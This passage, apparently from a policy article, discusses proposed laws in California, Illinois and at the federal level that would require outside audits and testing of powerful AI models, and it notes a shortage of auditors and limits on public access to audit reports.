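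Mandatory evaluation would remove that option. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes a June essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for mandatory outside testing of powerful models and for the power to block unsafe releases, as with aircraft. A draft federal bill would require large developers to hire a licensed auditor every six months. The Illinois legislature passed a bill this year, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, that requires yearly audits and gives auditors access to whatever material they reasonably need. There may not be enough auditors, since industry groups opposing an earlier version of California's register called the current supply "virtually non-existent". Under the Illinois bill, state officials can read the full reports, but developers only have to publish summaries, so a victim who wanted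 the details would probably have to sue first.
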